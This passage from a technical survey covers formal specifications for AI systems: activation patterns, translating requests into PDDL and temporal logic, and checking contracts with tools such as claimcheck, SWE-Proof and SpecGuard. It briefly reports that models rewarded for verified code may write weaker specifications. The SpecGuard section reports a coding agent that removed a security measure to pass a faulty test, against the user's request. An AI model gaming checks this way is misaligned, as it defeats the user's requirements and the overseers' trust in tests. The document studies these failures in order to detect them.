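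### Activation patterns as specifications

Local robustness covers only small regions around labelled inputs. In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) found that the regions they could verify were too small to contain other images from the test set. They proposed defining regions by the network's activation patterns, meaning which units are active (give a positive output). To build a pattern for a class, they run the network on many examples and keep the units that are nearly always active or nearly always inactive. A verifier then tries to prove that every input with this pattern is assigned that class.

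The example network from the second section has hidden units ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and outputs their sum, y. Suppose y > 0 means "high", and all the recorded "high" examples have the same activation pattern, with both units active. Every input with this pattern has y = 2x₁ > 0, so the verifier can prove that the network labels it "high". The pattern covers a quarter of the input square, whereas a box extending 0.1 in each direction around one example covers 1%. The verifier also doesn't have to split on either unit, because the pattern fixes their states.

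*Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) looks for the smallest patterns that still guarantee the class, since fewer conditions usually cover more inputs. In the example, the only condition needed is that the first unit is active, which is true for half the square. The paper uses ACAS Xu to illustrate why defining such regions by hand is impractical.

Activation patterns describe what a network has learned, including its mistakes. If a classifier recognises cows by the grass around them, images of empty meadows may also match its "cow" pattern, and a proof would guarantee that it labels those meadows as cows. People can inspect only a sample of the images that match a pattern.

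### Translating requests into planning language

A planner is a program that searches for actions leading from a starting state to a goal. Many planners read the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which uses one file for the possible actions and another for the objects, starting state and goal. *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models could write the second file from a description in English. Its benchmark has 145,918 pairs of descriptions and correct files, and a program checks whether a model's file describes the same problem as the correct one.

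Of the files GPT-4o wrote, 96.1% were valid PDDL and 94.4% had a solution, but only 24.8% described the right problem. The best model, a version of Gemma 2 27B trained on the task, reached 34.2%. A planner cannot detect that a file describes the wrong problem. If the user wants block A on block B and the file requires B on A, the planner finds a correct plan for the wrong goal. Many of the errors were simpler, with models declaring object types in domains that don't use types.

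Dantas and colleagues cite these figures as evidence that specification is the bottleneck for agent safety, but the models date from 2024. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) found that six models from 2025 gave correct answers for 92% to 96% of 90 goals. This task was easier because the models had to write only the goal, not the starting state. Half of the goals could not be expressed with the given actions and objects, and the correct answer was to say so. Each model still wrote a formal goal for two to four of these 45.

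In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) had a language model write complete PDDL problem files and correct them using feedback from a parser, a planner and a second language model. The files often passed all these checks but did not match the reference file, especially in problems with durations or numerical quantities. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 showed the same pattern.

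### Translating requests into temporal logic

Translation into temporal logic has also improved, though results vary greatly with the benchmark. In *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), 93.7% of the system's formulas were well formed but only 27.8% matched the intended meaning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, reached 15.4% on the same test. In November 2026, Schön, Banse and colleagues, in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026), reported much higher figures for newer models on other benchmarks. The table shows how often a formula was logically equivalent to the reference:

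| Translator | Robot instructions | Nested formulas of unfamiliar shape | Mine-rover commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.0% | 74.0% | 97.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.5% | 73.3% | 96.2% |
| Schön and colleagues' translator | 80.0% | 66.3% | 95.4% |

The translator in the last row is small enough to run on a robot. It chooses among fixed options instead of writing text, so its formulas are always well formed, but it can still choose the wrong option.

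Accuracy here means agreement with a reference formula, which is itself an interpretation. In one example from Schön and colleagues, a robot that comes to street 5 must from then on avoid parking lot 2 "until you reach house 4". They translate this instruction as

G(street_5 → (¬parking_lot_2 U house_4)).

The operator U requires that the robot eventually reach house 4. The English instruction could also mean that the robot need never go there, as long as it stays out of the parking lot.

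A translator must also connect each phrase to the right signal in the system. *GinSign* (2025) reports that an earlier translator, Lang2LTL, got the logical structure right every time on three benchmarks. When the test also required each proposition to refer to the correct part of the system, accuracy fell to between 38.8% and 73.6%. Signal temporal logic adds physical units and numerical thresholds, which *ReasonSTL* (2026) says most translation research has not dealt with. For example, "keep a safe distance" does not contain a number, so the translator has to find or invent one.

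### When the output is a program or a proof

When a language model's output is a formal object such as a program, a verifier can check it against a contract, a specification of what must hold before and after the program runs. For example, in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, the contract for swapping two numbers, x and y, requires x to end with y's old value and y with x's.

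This kind of verification avoids the scaling limits described in the third section because the verifier analyses only the program the language model writes, not the model itself. It proves that the program behaves correctly for every input the contract allows. A developer can write a separate contract for each task, and if the proof fails, the model can try again. Each new program needs its own proof, because a model that has written one correct program may still write an incorrect one later.

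Machine-checked mathematical proofs work similarly. The theorem's statement is the specification, and a small program checks every step. A reader who trusts the checker needs to read only the statement and its definitions, however long the proof is.

A model rewarded for generating verified code may learn to write weaker specifications. In *claimcheck*, Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work in which researchers guarded against this by searching for trivial programs that satisfied a specification. In another benchmark they cite, researchers read the specifications by hand and found that about a tenth were too weak and another sixth were poorly translated from the task.

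### claimcheck: translating the contract back into English

claimcheck tests whether a formal text matches the request it came from. One language model reads the contract and describes it in English without seeing the request. A second model compares this description with the request without seeing the contract. In one example, the request is to remove the first element of a list. The first model reports that the contract keeps "all elements except the last one", and the second model detects the mismatch.

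A model given both the request and the contract may treat them as consistent by default. When Amster and colleagues gave the first model the request, claimcheck missed more defects.

Claimcheck was tested on 3,234 pairs, each consisting of a request and either a Dafny contract or a theorem statement in one of the proof assistants Lean, Isabelle and Rocq. Of the 362 Dafny pairs, 120 were made defective by changing the contract and 62 by changing the request. All 182 defective programs still pass Dafny's verifier. Across the four languages, more than half of the correct pairs contain a contract or theorem statement that was rewritten without changing its meaning, so a model cannot score well just by noticing edits.

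The score, macro recall, is the average of the percentage of correct pairs that the method accepts and the percentage of defective pairs that it rejects. A method that accepts everything scores 50.

| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model sees both texts | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| Same, with a list of harmless rewrites and common errors | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
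| claimcheck | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

claimcheck's prompts also contain the list, so the second row is the fairer comparison. Most of the gain over that row comes from accepting more correct pairs. On Lean, claimcheck rejected only 88.4% of the defective statements, compared with 95.9% for the single model with the list. That is a disadvantage if missing a defect is worse than raising a false alarm.

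The advantage may also disappear as models improve. With Gemini 3.7 Flash as the judge, a single call already scored between 91.4 and 94.8. A version of claimcheck whose judge also saw the contract scored within one point of the single call with the list. The tests are fairly easy, since each contract or theorem is short and most of the defective Isabelle and Rocq statements are the negation of the correct one.

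### SWE-Proof: specifications for real software issues

*SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) added formal specifications to SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real issues from Python projects. In one issue, a plotting program cuts off part of a histogram. The specification requires the plot's bounds to contain every point, and each side to touch at least one point. Without the second condition, bounds that are much too wide would pass.

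SWE-Proof keeps the proofs manageable by modeling only the code that changes and using assumptions to describe the functions that code calls. Programs test these assumptions on many inputs. Each specification must accept a correct fix and reject the original bug. The verifiers cannot check most of this Python code directly, so they check a version in another language, and language models judge whether that version matches the real patch.

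Ma and colleagues then had Claude Opus 4.8 fix the issues with different kinds of help:

| What the agent had | Issues whose fix passed the hidden tests |
|---|---|
| The issue and the code | 85.0% |
| A verifier and a formal specification that the agent wrote itself | 83.8–85.6% |
| The functions and files to change | 88.2% |
| A correct formal specification and a verifier | 94.0–96.2% |
| A correct specification in structured English | 97.8% |

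A correct specification helped a great deal, but one the agent wrote did not. The English version did at least as well as the formal ones on the tests, so the improvement probably comes mostly from knowing what the fix should do. The agents that built the correct specifications had also seen the official fix and the hidden tests, which a developer with a new issue does not have.

Passing the tests did not always mean that a fix was right. A language model searched for inputs on which the unaided agent's fixes behaved differently from the official ones. For only 58.2% of the issues did the agent produce a fix that passed the tests and showed no difference in this search. The search found differences in almost a third of the fixes that passed the tests, though some of these may concern behaviour that the issue leaves open.

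For fixes based on the English specification, the share fell from 97.8% to 80.0% under the same search. For fixes based on a formal specification, it fell by only 0.9 percentage points on average when they also had to pass formal verification. Ma and colleagues conclude that only formal specifications close the gap left by tests. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the formal group was checked by proof instead of the search, and a proof does not cover any behaviour the specification leaves out.

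In a separate test, the model had to write a specification from the issue and the code alone. Only 56% of its specifications passed an audit by other language models. The most common fault, found in 42.5%, was covering only part of the required behaviour. A fix can satisfy such a specification and still leave the issue unresolved.

### SpecGuard: finding tests that contradict the request

*SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) uses formal specifications to detect faulty tests before a coding agent starts work. An agent that cannot satisfy both the request and the tests may cheat. In one case, an agent removed a security measure to pass a faulty test, despite being asked to keep it.

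SpecGuard uses three language-model agents. The first reads the request and the code, but not the tests, and writes a Lean program that models the intended behaviour. The second translates the tests into Lean. The third connects the two, and Lean checks whether the model program fails any test. For example, if the request requires four-digit years, the model program outputs "0001" for year 1, and Lean can prove that this contradicts a test whose expected output is "001".

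Biyani and Dvijotham tested SpecGuard on 349 SWE-bench tasks after changing a test in each to contradict the request. Depending on the language model, it detected 57.0% to 72.8% of the conflicts and proved 47.0% to 51.1% of them. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it wrongly reported "no conflict" in 8.1% of cases, compared with 39.8% for a language model that judged the task directly, and was inconclusive in another 34.9%. It raised false alarms on 6.0% of the unchanged tasks, compared with 2.3% for the direct judge.

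Some kinds of behaviour were much harder to formalise than others. The remaining cases in each row are conflicts that SpecGuard detected by running the model program but did not prove:

| What the specification had to describe | Proved | Inconclusive | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sequence of changing states | 68.5% | 22.2% | 5.6% |
| A result that depends only on explicit inputs | 63.4% | 27.6% | 0.8% |
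| Behaviour of the surrounding software framework | 51.0% | 35.3% | 8.6% |
| Data stored in the project for its tests | 25.0% | 41.7% | 27.4% |
| A complicated algorithm | 17.8% | 68.9% | 2.2% |

SpecGuard proved 55.0% of the conflicts when the issue mentioned the tested behaviour and 32.0% when it did not. In one case where it did not, the issue was about stacking matrices but the changed test was about multiplying them, and SpecGuard correctly returned "inconclusive".

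Of 99 wrong verdicts examined, 69% came from the step that connects the specification to the tests, and none came from Lean's proof checking. A proof can also succeed without establishing a real conflict. A manual review of 60 proved conflicts found 52 faithful formalisations, two weak ones and six spurious ones. In one of the spurious cases, the verdict happened to be right, but the connecting program always reported a failure without reading what the test required, so the proof would have succeeded for any test.

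Even a faithful model program can be too specific. If a request allows several correct outputs, the program still produces only one, so a valid test that expects another would look like a conflict.

SpecGuard did less well on real conflicts. Of 22 faulty tests from GitHub projects, it detected nine and proved eight of those, was inconclusive on twelve and missed one. On 187 small programming problems with clear descriptions, 180 of its specifications were provably equivalent to human-written ones. Language models can therefore write good specifications for small, well-described tasks, but large projects with vague requests remain difficult.

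### Who decides whether the formula is right

Mining and translation reduce the work of writing logic, but someone still has to judge whether the result matches what they wanted, which is usually easier than writing the logic themselves. For example, a person who cannot read Dafny can still see that the description "all elements except the last one" is wrong when they wanted to remove the first.

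Automatic checks can leave fewer errors for people to find. In tests on Dafny, claimcheck accepted 91.7% of correct pairs and rejected 94.5% of defective ones. Suppose it performed equally well on 1,000 specifications of which 56% were faithful, the share found in the SWE-Proof audit. It would accept about 514 faithful specifications and 24 unfaithful ones, and wrongly reject 46 faithful ones. About one in 22 accepted specifications would therefore be wrong. The rate would probably be higher for real software, because its specifications are longer than the short contracts in the claimcheck tests.

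Using separate models for separate steps helps only if they make different mistakes. If two models misinterpret an ambiguous request in the same way, their agreement wrongly suggests that the interpretation is correct.

claimcheck also treats the request as correct, so it cannot detect that a user asked for the wrong thing. A request may also leave the relevant behaviour open. In 51 of SpecGuard's 349 tasks, the changed test concerned behaviour that the issue did not specify at all. A better translator could not have settled those cases, because someone first had to decide what the software should do.
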